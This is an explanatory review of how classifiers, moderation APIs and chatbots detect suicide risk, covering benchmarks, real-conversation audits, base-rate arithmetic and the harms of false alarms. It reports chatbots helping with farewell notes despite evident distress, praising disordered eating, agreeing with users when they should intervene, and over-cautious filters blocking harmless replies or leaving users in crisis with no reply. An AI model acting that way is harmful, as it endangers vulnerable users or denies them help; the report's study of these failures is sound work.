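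More elaborate use of language models mostly didn't help. Asking Haiku to reason step by step lowered its macro F1 from 0.562 to 0.435. A majority vote of three models scored 0.542, and a pipeline that added a risk profile, the API's scores and a final adjudicating model scored 0.503. Putting labelled examples in the prompt helped more. On the 452 posts not set aside as examples, Haiku's kappa rose from 0.698 with no examples to 0.769 with about 32, although its macro F1 hardly changed.

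#### The Ideation level

Every method did badly on Ideation, the level that includes hopelessness and feeling like a burden. Labelling all 516 posts as Ideation would give an F1 of 0.19. The API's F1 was 0.154 with one set of cutoffs and 0.175 with the other. The trained encoders scored 0.15 to 0.21, and the word-count models never predicted Ideation. The best result, 0.324, came from Gemini 2.5 Flash with an instruction to choose the higher level when in doubt.

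The student's message would probably belong at this level, so better prompting hasn't solved the school's main problem. However, the low scores don't show that the models miss such messages. A model that labels an Ideation post as Behavior has detected it but overestimated its severity, which is a much less serious mistake than labeling it as Indicator.

#### Short sentences written by a clinician

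For a second test, a clinician wrote 450 single sentences in ten categories. The researchers dropped the 45 deliberately ambiguous ones and assigned the rest to the four levels: 180 to Indicator, 90 to Ideation, 90 to Behavior and 45 to Attempt. Indicator had a broader meaning here than on Reddit and covered ordinary statements such as "My shoes are tied." Ideation included "I am tired of being alive."

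| Method | Macro F1 | Kappa | High-risk F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation API, fixed cutoffs | 0.317 | 0.410 | 0.430 |
| Moderation API, weighted scores | 0.354 | 0.393 | 0.403 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.627 | 0.845 | 0.890 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.546 | 0.804 | 0.872 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.671 | 0.878 | 0.879 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.737 | 0.896 | 0.932 |

The prompted models did better on these sentences than on the Reddit posts, and the API did much worse. This is good evidence that the same prompt can work on two very different kinds of text. But the sentences were easier, since each made one clear point and none was ambiguous, unlike the student's message. The results also don't include the trained classifiers, so they don't show whether a model trained on the Reddit posts would have worked on the sentences.

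Step-by-step reasoning raised Haiku's accuracy from 0.721 to 0.765 but lowered its kappa from 0.878 to 0.830. Krishnan and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps on short text but causes errors on long posts. The accuracy figures fit that explanation better than the kappas do.

#### Why the API's score fell

The API's high-risk F1 fell from about 0.86 on Reddit to between 0.40 and 0.43 on the sentences. Part of the drop comes from the mix of items. High-risk items made up 65% of the Reddit posts (335 of 516) but only 33% of the sentences (135 of 405). If a program flags everything, its recall is 1 and its precision equals the share of high-risk items, p, so

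F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

A program that flags everything scores 0.79 on Reddit and 0.50 on the sentences. The API's 0.86 on Reddit is only 0.07 above that baseline, and its score on the sentences is below it.

The mix can't explain the whole drop. If the API had kept the recall and false-alarm rate that gave it an F1 of 0.86 on Reddit, its F1 on the sentences would have been at least 0.62. It must have had lower recall or a higher false-alarm rate on the sentences.

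Krishnan and colleagues say the API escalated too many lower-risk sentences. Their own figures show that it must also have missed many high-risk ones. Let R be the API's recall and A the number of false alarms. With 135 high-risk sentences,

F1 = (2 × 135R) / (135R + A + 135)

Setting F1 to 0.43 and solving for R gives

R = 0.43 × (135 + A) / (270 − 0.43 × 135)

For a fixed F1, more false alarms imply a higher recall. The API could have raised at most 270 false alarms, one for each lower-risk sentence, so its recall was at most 0.82. It therefore missed at least 24 of the 135 high-risk sentences.

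The API's accuracy lowers this limit further. With fixed cutoffs, it gave 205 of the 405 sentences exactly the right level, so at least 205 were on the correct side of the line between low and high risk:

(270 − A) + 135R ≥ 205

The number of false alarms therefore can't exceed 65 + 135R. Putting this limit into the F1 equation lowers the maximum recall to about 0.56, so the API missed at least 60 high-risk sentences. With weighted scores, the same calculation gives a maximum recall of 0.47 and at least 72 misses.

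The cutoffs may partly explain the missed sentences. The researchers chose them using Reddit posts, and a short sentence may score lower than a long post full of distress, even if both describe a plan. If so, new cutoffs could catch some of the sentences that were missed. A school that copied a cutoff from another service could have the same problem.

#### What the comparison can't separate

*Beyond the Flag* says in its full title that clinical framing closes the gap between moderation and risk measurement, but its experiment doesn't isolate framing, as Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge. The API and the language models differ in training and purpose as well as in instructions. A better test would compare the same language model's risk ratings with and without Kim's definitions in the prompt. The researchers tried three versions of the prompt on Gemini, with macro F1 scores between 0.508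 and 0.526, but all three contained the definitions.

Shelat and colleagues' experiment with codebook descriptions, described earlier, came closer to such a test because it kept the model's size and training data the same. Its result suggests that definitions help, but it is still unknown how much of the API's deficit they explain.

Kim also wrote the definitions and the prompt before labelling all the Reddit posts, so the labels couldn't influence either. But the language models received Kim's rules for difficult cases and the API did not, so some of the models' advantage may be agreement with one psychiatrist. Krishnan and colleagues say the most valuable next step would be for a second clinical team to write its own definitions and label the posts independently.

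### Fine-tuning on mental-health text

A vendor might offer the school a language model with extra training on mental-health text. *Evaluating the effect of mental health finetuning* (2026), by Mark Kalinich and colleagues, gives little reason to prefer one. According to the summary by Krishnan and colleagues, the study tested 127 open-weight language models, with 270 million to 70 billion parameters, on three tasks that used synthetic text reviewed by psychiatrists. One task was to detect suicidal ideation. Newer models, larger models and models with general instruction training did better. Versions tuned on mental-health, medical or safety data showed no reliable gain over the models they started from.

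*Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation* (Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues, 2026), a second study by many of the same researchers, also found that larger and newer models detected suicidal ideation better. On the Reddit posts in *Beyond the Flag*, however, GPT-4o's macro F1 was only 0.02 higher than GPT-4o-mini's, and Claude Fable 5 did worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5. The 127 models included some very small ones, so part of the effect of size may come from models that could barely do the task.

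Earlier results were more favourable to fine-tuning. *The Application and Ethical Implication of Generative AI in Mental Health*, a systematic review, describes two models fine-tuned on mental-health data, Mental-Alpaca and Mental-FLAN-T5. Their balanced accuracy (the average recall across classes) was 10.9% better than GPT-3.5's and 4.8% better than GPT-4's, although both fine-tuned models were far smaller than GPT-4. General models have since improved a great deal, which may have removed this advantage.

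"Fine-tuning" can also mean either training on labelled examples of the target task or training on general mental-health text. Feng and colleagues and SuiChat-CN both reported good results from the first kind. General training doesn't teach a model where a particular service draws the line between two levels of risk, so a few hundred labelled messages from the school's own inbox might be more useful than a model trained on general mental-health text.

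The finding by Kalinich and colleagues is also limited in what it shows about implicit language, because their yes-or-no task counted both a passive wish to be dead and a detailed plan as "yes". A model with specialist training could still be better at telling the two apart.

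## Detecting risk inside chatbot conversations

Unlike a classifier for posts, a chatbot can ask a question. If the school ran a chatbot and a student typed that everyone at home would have an easier year without her, the chatbot could ask what she meant, but only if some part of the system detected the hint. As with the replies to DeepSuiMind posts, a poor reply doesn't prove that a model missed the hint, yet several recent evaluations measure detection only through the reply.

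### A classifier, a model and a banner

*Beyond Simulations* describes how Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI, detects and responds to risk. The model that writes Ash's replies is trained on when to refer someone to a crisis service such as 988, the US suicide and crisis line. A separate classifier checks the user's messages without access to the model's replies. Its first stage converts the text to numbers and flags anything that might indicate risk. A slower language model then checks the flagged messages to remove false alarms. If it confirms a risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and ways to reach a person. Ash also monitors the model's replies more closely for the next five turns or until the session ends, whichever comes first.

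Only the classifier controls the banner, so the banner can appear while the model continues an ordinary conversation. This suits someone who mentions suicidal thoughts from years ago and wants to talk about how they recovered. The model can also give crisis resources when the classifier misses a sign of risk. One Ash user set up a code in which shapes and symbols stood for self-harm or suicidal thoughts and colours showed how strong they were. When the user later sent only the symbols and colours, the classifier didn't flag the message, but the model recognised the code and offered crisis resources.

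### Hints spread over several messages

The code made sense only to a reader who remembered the earlier explanation. In other conversations no single message explains the rest, and the concern comes from several harmless remarks together. Suppose a student sends the school's chatbot these invented messages over half an hour:

- "Can you help me word an apology to my brother?"
- "I gave my guitar to a friend today."
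- "Who looks after a dog if its owner can't?"
- "I feel calmer than I have in months."

Assume that 2% of students who use the chatbot have suicidal thoughts, and that each remark is three times as common among them as among other students. The odds start at 1 to 49. One remark raises them to 3 to 49, a probability of about 6%. If the remarks are independent of one another, all four raise the odds to 3⁴ to 49, or 81 to 49, a probability of about 62%.

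A classifier that scores each message separately never gives a score above 6%, and lowering its threshold to 6% would flag every student who gives away a guitar. A model that receives the whole conversation can combine the four remarks, but it may combine them wrongly because such remarks are rarely independent, and a student about to move abroad might send all of them.

A model with access to the whole conversation may still use it poorly. Kalinich and colleagues concluded in their second study, described earlier, that the course of a conversation can make a language model worse at detecting suicidal ideation.

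The chatbot's own replies also shape the rest of the conversation. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) examined this with simulated users. According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*, concerning chatbot behaviour in the 810 conversations built up gradually more often than it came from a single reply. Reassurance that would be kind in one message could reinforce a harmful belief when repeated. This is a good reason not to judge a chatbot by one reply, but it doesn't show how many suicidal users the chatbots failed to recognise.

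### The Verily safety filter

Many tests of safety filters still use single messages. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tests a filter made by Verily, the health company where most of the researchers work. The filter is a language model prompted to identify whether a message shows a crisis and, if so, what kind.

The team used language models to write 1,800 test messages. Half were crisis messages, 100 in each of nine categories: suicide, self-harm, psychosis, eating disorders, substance misuse, abuse, neglect, violence towards others, and a mixture of these. The other half covered routine health matters such as appointments, insurance and test results. Two clinicians labelled every message as crisis or non-crisis and agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.99).

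| | Crisis messages missed (of 900) | False alarms (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| Verily filter | 9 | 7 |
| OpenAI moderation API | 523 | 1 |
| NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails | 217 | 220 |

The filter's recall was 0.990 and its specificity, the share of non-crisis messages it did not flag, was 0.992. The comparison with the other two products is of limited use because neither was designed to cover all of Verily's categories. For example, a moderation API with no category for neglect will miss messages about neglect.

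The test was also easy, as the clinicians' agreement suggests. About 91% of the crisis messages stated the risk directly, and a filter can separate "I want to kill myself" from a question about insurance without understanding hints. The filter did well on the ambiguous messages, finding at least 89% of them even if they included all nine misses. But there were only about 80, and they covered every kind of crisis; the published example is about being scared of someone at home. If the researchers spread them evenly across crisis types, only about nine concerned suicide.

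#### Outside data

Nelson and colleagues ran an outside test on 794 messages about suicide and self-harm from a safety dataset published by NVIDIA. Half were crisis messages. Two clinicians reviewed the existing labels and changed 55 of them, about 7%.

The filter's recall barely changed, at 0.982, but its specificity fell to 0.859. It raised about 56 false alarms in 397 non-crisis messages, compared with 7 in 900 before, probably because these non-crisis messages were on the same subject as the crisis ones, so a mention of self-harm was no longer enough to tell them apart. OpenAI's API found 88% of the crisis messages, up from 42% of Verily's, probably because it covers suicide and self-harm. Its specificity was 0.899 and NVIDIA's product's was 0.886, and the differences among the three were small enough to be chance. NVIDIA's product had an advantage because some of these messages were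 in its training data.

The lower specificity matters a great deal when few messages come from people in crisis. If π is the base rate,

precision = (recall × π) / (recall × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

Nelson and colleagues project a precision of 0.716 at a 2% base rate, using the results on their own messages. The same formula gives the other figures in this table.

| Base rate | Precision, with results on Verily's messages | Precision, with results on NVIDIA's messages |
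|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| 10% | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| 2% | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| 1% | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| 0.1% | 0.11 | 0.01 |

At 2%, about seven in ten alerts are correct in the first column and about one in eight in the second. Which figure applies depends on which test better represents the messages the filter will receive. A school chatbot that mostly helps with timetables might be closer to the first column, while one that students use to talk about their mood would probably be closer to the second. Nelson and colleagues conclude that even the best filters will raise too many false alarms to run without human review, and the second column strongly supports that conclusion.

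Neither test covers a whole conversation, where even a low false-alarm rate per message can become a nuisance. If a student sends 15 harmless messages and the filter checks each one separately, a specificity of 0.992 gives about an 11% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.992¹⁵). With a specificity of 0.859, the chance is about 90%. The real figures would be lower if false alarms cluster in the same conversations.

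### Real conversations with Ash

*Beyond Simulations*, several of whose authors work for Slingshot AI, used samples of 10,000 Ash conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December. A language model checked each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Clinicians then reviewed the conversations that the model had flagged but Ash's own classifier had not.

| | September | December |
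|---|---|---|
| Judge's readings needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Conversations flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Also detected by Ash's classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Reviewed by clinicians | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed as suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed, and no crisis resources given | 3 | 0 |

Ash's classifier therefore missed 80 confirmed cases, and the conversational model gave crisis resources in 77 of them. This is good evidence for having two separate layers. The other three cases all involved self-harm without suicidal intent. In one, the user wrote the ambiguous abbreviation "SH". In another, the model got the user to promise to contact someone but didn't give a hotline until two sessions later. In the third, the model helped calm the user but offered no resources, although the user had received some a week earlier and received some again three days later.

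The team reports a failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 in 800. The 800 include every conversation the judge flagged, even the 264 in which clinicians found no suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Among the 80 cases that depended on the conversational model, the failure rate was nearly 4%.

#### The blinded sample of 600

Clinicians in the review never saw conversations that both the judge and the classifier had missed. The researchers therefore drew 600 of the 20,000 conversations at random and gave them to clinicians who didn't know what either program had decided. The clinicians found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. Ash had given crisis resources in all six, and the judge had flagged all six, along with five others without such content.

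Ash could still fail in some conversations even though it had no failures in 600. If p is the true share of conversations in which Ash fails, the chance of seeing no failures in 600 is (1 − p)⁶⁰⁰, which equals 0.05 when p is about 3/600, or 0.5%. This shortcut is called the *rule of three*, which puts the upper 95% limit on the failure rate at about 3/n after no failures in n cases.

The 0.5% limit applies to all conversations, most of which contain no risk. In 20,000 conversations, it allows up to 100 failures. If 2% of the conversations contained risk, 100 failures would be a quarter of the 400 at-risk conversations. If only 1% contained risk, as in the sample, Ash could fail in half of the at-risk conversations and still meet the limit.

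A rate of 2% is plausible, since six cases in 600 are compatible with anything from about 0.4% to 2.2%. Ash gave resources in all six at-risk conversations, but the 95% confidence interval for that proportion runs from 54% to 100%. To show that Ash fails in no more than 5% of at-risk conversations, the researchers would need about 60 such conversations without a failure. If 1% of conversations are at-risk, clinicians would have to read about 6,000 to find 60.

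The sample also allows a rough estimate of how much risk the classifier misses on its own. If 1% of the 20,000 conversations contained risk, there were about 200 at-risk conversations, and the classifier missed at least 80 of them, or 40%. At the highest plausible rate of risk, it still missed at least 18%, so the system evidently relies heavily on the conversational model.

The team also estimates that Ash failed in 3 to 5.5 of the 20,000 conversations. The higher figure comes from dividing the three known failures by 0.541, the lower confidence limit for the judge's recall. This assumes that the judge detects Ash's failures as reliably as it detects other at-risk conversations, which seems optimistic because a hint too subtle for Ash's model is probably harder for another language model to detect too. It is somewhat reassuring that, in the September data, none of the 318 conversations the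 judge flagged in only one or two of its four readings was a failure. Conversations that the judge never flagged could still include failures.

The study also doesn't report how often Ash gave crisis resources to people who weren't at risk, and a chatbot that gave them to everyone would have had no failures. The participants had agreed to share their data for research, and people who hide suicidal thoughts may be less willing to do that.

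### Subtle cues and indirect requests

Tests with simulated users can include as many difficult cases as researchers want, so they aren't limited to finding six in 600. The company mpathic created one such test, mPACT, and published its first results in May 2026. The suicide benchmark tested six models using 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns, designed by 50 licensed clinicians, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues*. The scenarios included explicit and subtle signs of risk, and trained clinicians rated how well each model detected the risk, interpreted it and replied.

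mpathic's own announcement, *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots––Including Claude, ChatGPT, and Gemini* (2026), reports that models often recognised distress even when the user didn't state the risk directly, but that their replies were less consistently adequate for a crisis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score for suicide risk, and GPT-5.2 was notable for avoiding harmful replies. Danielle Schlosser, one of mpathic's founders, was more critical of their detection in an interview with Axios, saying that almost all the models had trouble with less obvious signs. GeekWire reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash did well with obvious signs of suicide risk but less well with subtle early ones.

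These statements can all be true, but without scores for explicit and subtle cases, readers can't tell how large the difference was. The clearest examples of missed hints come from mpathic's separate test on eating disorders, where every model did worse. In one conversation, a user casually mentioned a clear sign of disordered eating and the chatbot praised it. Users often describe such behaviour as discipline or healthy living, so the result may not apply to suicidal thoughts. The company also consults for several leading AI labs, so it has an interest in how these results look, although it says it applies the same standards to everyone.

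Sometimes a person's requests to the chatbot reveal the risk, such as asking for a short story about a character who says goodbye, or for help with a letter for their family to keep. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 multi-turn conversations with users experiencing suicidal ideation, psychosis or mania, and measured 14 behaviours in dozens of models. To make the simulated users more realistic, it used anonymised patterns that OpenAI and Anthropic had extracted from real chats.

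Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* reports that newer models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide explicitly. But most were too willing to help with suicide-related fiction, farewell notes and practical preparations for death, even when the earlier conversation should have made the user's distress clear. Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, attributes this partly to the models' difficulty detecting risk.

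Missed distress can't be the whole explanation, because Axios also reports that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appeared in the same reply. A reply might encourage someone to seek support and then include the farewell note they requested. The encouragement suggests that the model had detected the distress, so better detection alone wouldn't fix the reply. The article gives no rates for missed distress or for mixed replies. Refusing all such requests would be a poor solution, because novelists write about suicide and people with terminal illnesses write farewell letters.

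### Recognising distress and referring people to help

Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reported for TIME that chatbots are good at spotting distress but often fail to refer people to resources. The report appears to be based on *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company Scale AI that came out the same month with the same two findings. The researchers tested 25 models on 718 simulated conversations. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages and edited a list of requirements for each conversation, such as recognising a possible suicide attempt or giving the number of a suitable crisis line. Three language models then judged whether each reply met the requirements.

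The median model met 82.5% of the requirements for recognising distress, by weight, and 70.3% of those for offering resources. When a model met every recognition requirement, it still missed at least one resource requirement 35.3% of the time.

A conversation could fall short by missing one requirement and still offer help. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations that fell short and found that 94.5% included some route to human help, and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. Only 5.5% offered no route. Multiplying that by the 35.3% that fell short gives about 2% of the conversations in which the model had fully recognised the distress. Some coverage described a much worse failure, including *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* (Voss, 2026), which said that models failed to refer users to resources such as suicide hotlines in 35% of test conversations.

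Most of the shortfall therefore came from incomplete or generic advice, but some came from the scoring rule, which counted only the final reply. In 21% of the longer conversations that Rein and colleagues examined, the model had earlier suggested a way to get help but didn't repeat it at the end. A person who received a hotline number two messages ago may not need it again, although a reminder could still help.

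Other simulations also found problems with referral. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* describes a 2025 study in which general chatbots failed to refer simulated teenagers to appropriate resources in about 25% of conversations. Rein and colleagues cite a test of ten models on another benchmark, VERA-MH. The models were best at detecting risk, but none scored above 30 out of 100 for guiding people to human care. These figures use different definitions of an adequate referral, so they don't show which models are safest.

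#### How well the models recognised distress

The 35.3% figure leaves out every attempt in which a model did not fully recognise the distress, and there were more of these than the TIME headline suggests. Each of the 25 models had three attempts at each of the 713 conversations that had both recognition and resource requirements, or 53,475 attempts in total. The models met every recognition requirement in 36,337 of them (68%). They missed at least one in the other 17,138, more than the 12,824 attempts in which they recognised the distress fully but fell short on resources.

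A reply can fail a recognition requirement even when it responds to the person's distress. Clinicians gave the same verdict on these requirements only 75.1% of the time. Rein and colleagues think this is because the instructions didn't specify whether a reply had to mention the danger or could show recognition through its actions. A chatbot that calmly asks the student what "without me around" means is responding to the hint, but a strict judge might mark the reply as failing to identify suicide risk.

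The results on subtle cues are compatible with the TIME headline because 553 of the 718 conversations, or 77%, expressed distress explicitly. The study labels the other 165 implicit but doesn't report scores for them separately. If a model met 90% of the recognition requirements in the explicit conversations and 57% in the implicit ones, and both kinds had similar requirements, its overall score would be about 82.5%, the same as the median. A model that did equally well on both kinds could also have that score.

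The conversations were also short. Most had either one user message or three, and the users' messages didn't change in response to what the chatbot wrote. Models scored lower on the longer conversations (68.5% against 74.2%), but these may have been harder. The researchers tried to measure whether replies became less safe turn by turn, but gave up because clinicians' ratings of individual turns agreed barely more than they would by chance.

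They also released 20 conversations of about 40 turns in which testers tried to provoke bad behaviour from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Eighteen contained at least one violation, most often the model agreeing with the user when it should have intervened. These testers don't resemble most people seeking help, so the results show that long conversations can go wrong but not how often they do.

#### Filters between the user and the model

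In the same study, Claude Fable 5 gave an empty final reply in 7.5% of its attempts, probably because a separate filter had blocked the conversation. This happened in 34.2% of attempts at conversations with escalating agitation but only 0.8% of those about suicidal ideation or planning, so the filter was evidently reacting to something other than suicide risk. Someone in crisis would have received no reply, and a test that counted refusals as safe would have scored that as a safe response.

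Rein and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model's developer or the service they used to reach it had applied the filter, so people who use the consumer app might not encounter it. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared ChatGPT's ordinary chat interface with the same models reached through the programming interface that most automated tests use, and the results differed considerably over 56 conversations of 20 turns. A school choosing a chatbot would therefore need to test the finished product, including any classifier and banner, as students would use it.

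## What transfer failures mean for using these tools

Suppose a platform runs a classifier on a million messages, each from a different person. A thousand of these people are at risk: 600 say so explicitly and 400 only hint at it. The classifier learned mostly from explicit posts, so it flags 97% of the explicit messages but only 60% of the implicit ones. It also flags 1% of the messages from people who aren't at risk. The table compares these results with those at a lower cutoff. All the figures are invented.

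| | Higher cutoff | Lower cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, explicit messages | 97% | 99% |
| Recall, implicit messages | 60% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 3% |
| At-risk people found | 822 | 914 |
| At-risk people missed | 178 (160 implicit) | 86 (80 implicit) |
| False alarms | 9,990 | 29,970 |
| Precision | 7.6% | 3.0% |

At the lower cutoff, the classifier finds 92 more people, 80 of whom only hinted at their risk. It also raises 19,980 more false alarms, about 217 for each extra person found. Overall accuracy would be a useless guide here, because a program that flagged nobody would correctly classify about 99.9% of messages, more than the classifier's 99.0% or so at the higher cutoff.

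### Three responses to a flag

Whether 92 people are worth 19,980 false alarms depends on what the platform does when it flags someone.

| Response | If the person is at risk | If the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Show a helpline number | They learn where to get help, but have to make contact themselves | They see a notice they don't need |
| Send the message to a human reviewer | Someone can interpret the hint and ask about it | Staff lose time, and a stranger reads a private message |
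| Contact a parent or the police | Help may arrive even if they wouldn't have asked for it | They may face a family conflict or a frightening visit |

Let p be the probability that a flagged person is at risk, B the benefit of the response to someone at risk, and C its harm to someone who isn't. The response does more good than harm on average when

p × B > (1 − p) × C

Among the extra messages flagged at the lower cutoff, p is 92 in 20,072, or about 0.5%. Showing those people a helpline number is worthwhile if it helps someone at risk more than 217 times as much as it bothers someone who isn't. That is plausible, because most people can ignore a notice in a second or two. Calling the police on the same evidence would be very hard to justify, since even at the higher cutoff there would be about 12 mistaken calls for each correct one.

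The platform can therefore use both cutoffs. It could show a helpline number to all 30,884 people above the lower cutoff and have staff read only the 10,812 messages above the higher one. After reading a message, and preferably speaking to the person, staff could decide whether to involve anyone else.

A chatbot that shows a helpline notice should also reply to the user. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for a workshop run by the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) warn that a chatbot that ends the conversation may be abandoning someone in a crisis.

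The response also has to fit the severity of what the person has expressed. Krishnan and colleagues link each of their four risk levels to a clinical response. At the lowest level, making sure that resources are available is enough. Passive ideation calls for a conversation, a safety plan and follow-up, while signs of planning call for prompt evaluation. A recent or imminent attempt is an emergency. The scheme is sensible, but it relies on recognising passive ideation, which every method they tested did badly.

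### Benefits and harms

An imperfect classifier may find people whom nobody else would. If no one would otherwise read the million messages, all 822 people found at the higher cutoff are a gain, including the 240 who only hinted. If staff already read every message, the classifier can only help them reach urgent ones sooner.

The school is probably in the second position. If its inbox receives 5,000 messages a year and the rates in the example apply, the classifier would flag about 54 messages, four of them from at-risk students, and miss about one other at-risk student. A counsellor could read all 5,000 messages, which average only about 25 per school day, so the school would do better to have every message read and use the classifier only to decide which to read first.

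The evidence of benefit mostly concerns speed. The telehealth detector described earlier cut response times from hours to minutes, and Burkhardt and colleagues estimated how many minutes their model would save. *Beyond Simulations* measured whether users received crisis resources. These are useful steps towards helping someone, but none of the three results shows whether suicidal thoughts eased or fewer people attempted suicide.

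#### False reassurance

A message that the classifier doesn't flag can still be worrying. Suppose the 400 implicit messages resemble 3,600 gloomy messages from people who aren't at risk, so that one in ten messages of this kind is a real hint. The classifier flags 60% of the real hints and 20% of the others, leaving 160 real hints among 3,040 unflagged messages. The probability of risk for an unflagged message is therefore about 5%, down from 10% but still more than 50 times the average for all messages. A counsellor worried by the student's message about an easier year should still be worried if the classifier gave it a low score.

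Risk labels assigned by people can mislead in the same way. Saltz and Leibowicz report that mental-health professionals debate whether to assign risk levels at all, partly because someone labelled low-risk may soon act on suicidal thoughts they never expressed. This concern supports treating "not flagged" as missing information, but it doesn't show how often staff become less vigilant because a classifier flagged nothing.

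#### Unwanted intervention

People with experience of suicidal crises told Saltz and Leibowicz that emergency intervention can do harm, especially to members of minority groups at higher risk of police violence. Some avoid helplines because they fear involuntary psychiatric detention. These accounts came from consultations, so they show that the harms are real concerns but not how common they are.

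A correct flag doesn't always justify a forceful response either. The primer quotes an estimate by Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, that three or four in every hundred people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years. The others may badly need help, but police sent to all hundred would mostly visit people who were not about to die.

#### Deterred disclosure

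A student who expects the school to call her parents may stop writing about suicidal thoughts or start hinting at them. Monitoring itself may also deter people from disclosing such thoughts. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that detecting suicide risk may require operators to analyse conversations and keep sensitive mental-health information.

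Deterrence would also make the classifier less effective. If 200 of the 600 people who wrote explicitly began to hint instead, the classifier would find 748 people at the higher cutoff, down from 822, even though the model and the number of people at risk were the same. The fear of detention that Saltz and Leibowicz describe makes this plausible. To measure the effect, a service would have to compare how openly people write before and after they learn about the monitoring.

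#### Overloaded reviewers

If each flagged message takes two minutes to read, review takes about 360 hours at the higher cutoff and about 1,030 at the lower one. That is roughly seven more hours for each extra person found. Some services couldn't review even the correct flags. Krishnan and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure of more than 1.2 million users a week whose conversations contain explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. At two minutes each, reading one message from every such user would take 1,000 full-time staff.

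More alarms can also make reviewers less careful. Suppose they recognise 95% of the at-risk people flagged at the higher cutoff, but only 85% at the lower one because they are tired and see far more false alarms. They would then recognise about 781 people at the higher cutoff and 777 at the lower, so the extra flags would not increase the number of people recognised. Krishnan and colleagues warn that treating every disclosure as an emergency would exhaust crisis services, but their experiment measured ratings of posts, not reviewers' work.

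In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) built a safety check for mental-health chatbots' replies and measured the downside of making it cautious. A language model answers 15 factual questions about the conversation, a text search looks for crisis numbers, and fixed rules determine whether the reply is acceptable. If the model can't tell whether there is a sign of crisis, the system treats one as present.

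The system had a false-alarm rate of 48.1% for crises, compared with 28.4% when the same language model judged conversations directly. After the team revised its rules and questions, the system blocked 16% of replies to 500 borderline health prompts that most of a panel of safety models had considered harmless, up from 6%. The rate rose mainly because the new wording changed the model's answers to the factual questions. Lyu and colleagues have no evidence on whether their cautious default catches crises that the alternatives would miss. The two clinicians on the project chose to keep the default after seeing the drawbacks.

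### Asking about suicide directly

Asking someone directly about suicidal thoughts can resolve cases that a classifier's cutoff can't. Crisis hotlines use an approach called QPR ("question, persuade, refer"), in which people without clinical training learn to ask someone about suicidal thoughts, encourage them to accept help and direct them to it. Wiebel, Eijsbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses*, cite meta-analyses and reviews in which questions about suicide did not appear to cause or increase suicidal thoughts.

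Their own study tested whether a direct question also helps a language-based model. They recruited adults in the US and UK, about half of whom reported a diagnosis of depression or anxiety. Participants described their mental health over the past two weeks in their own words and answered a separate question about suicidal thoughts, plans and attempts. A language model converted the answers to numbers, which a regression used to estimate how much support each person needed, from 1 (none) to 5 (a potential crisis).

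Estimates for 600 people based only on the general answer had a correlation of 0.79 with ratings by psychology students, where 1 is a perfect match. Adding the answer about suicide raised the correlation to 0.84, more than any other single addition. The researchers then tested two versions on 212 other people.

| Correlation with | General answer only | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Psychotherapists' ratings of need for support | 0.77 | 0.82 |
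| Score on a suicidality questionnaire | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Score on a depression questionnaire | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The largest gain was in suicidality, so people's general descriptions apparently left much of it out. One item on that questionnaire, "I thought the world would be better off without me", is close to what the student may have meant.

The improvement can't be attributed to the direct question alone, because the full version also included people's medical history and the words they chose to describe their depression, from options that included "suicidal". The model was also trained to estimate need for support instead of suicide risk, and it tended to underestimate that need in the people who had the most, which would be a serious fault in a crisis detector.

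The model's input also needs to include each question with its answer. "No, never" is ambiguous by itself, and Wiebel and colleagues got significantly better results when they put each question before its answer. A school that classified only students' replies would lose this benefit.

Participants may have found it easier to answer honestly in the study than students would at school. Before answering, participants had to confirm that they understood the survey was anonymous and that nobody could contact them about their answers. Students know that a counsellor can contact them, which may discourage some from answering and encourage others who want help.

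Asking every student directly about suicidal thoughts could still reach some whom no text classifier can find. In the earlier example, 40 of the 100 students with suicidal thoughts wrote only about timetables. If the school's form included a direct question and half of those 40 answered yes, the school would find 20 more students. It shouldn't treat a "no" as proof of safety, because many of the inpatients in Busch and colleagues' study had denied suicidal thoughts before they died. The form should immediately show anyone who answers "yes" how to reach a person who is available then, even at midnight.

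### SB 243 and other state laws

Some US states now require companies to look for suicidal thoughts in chatbot conversations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. Operators must have a protocol for referring users to crisis services if they express suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. Operators must also use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation".

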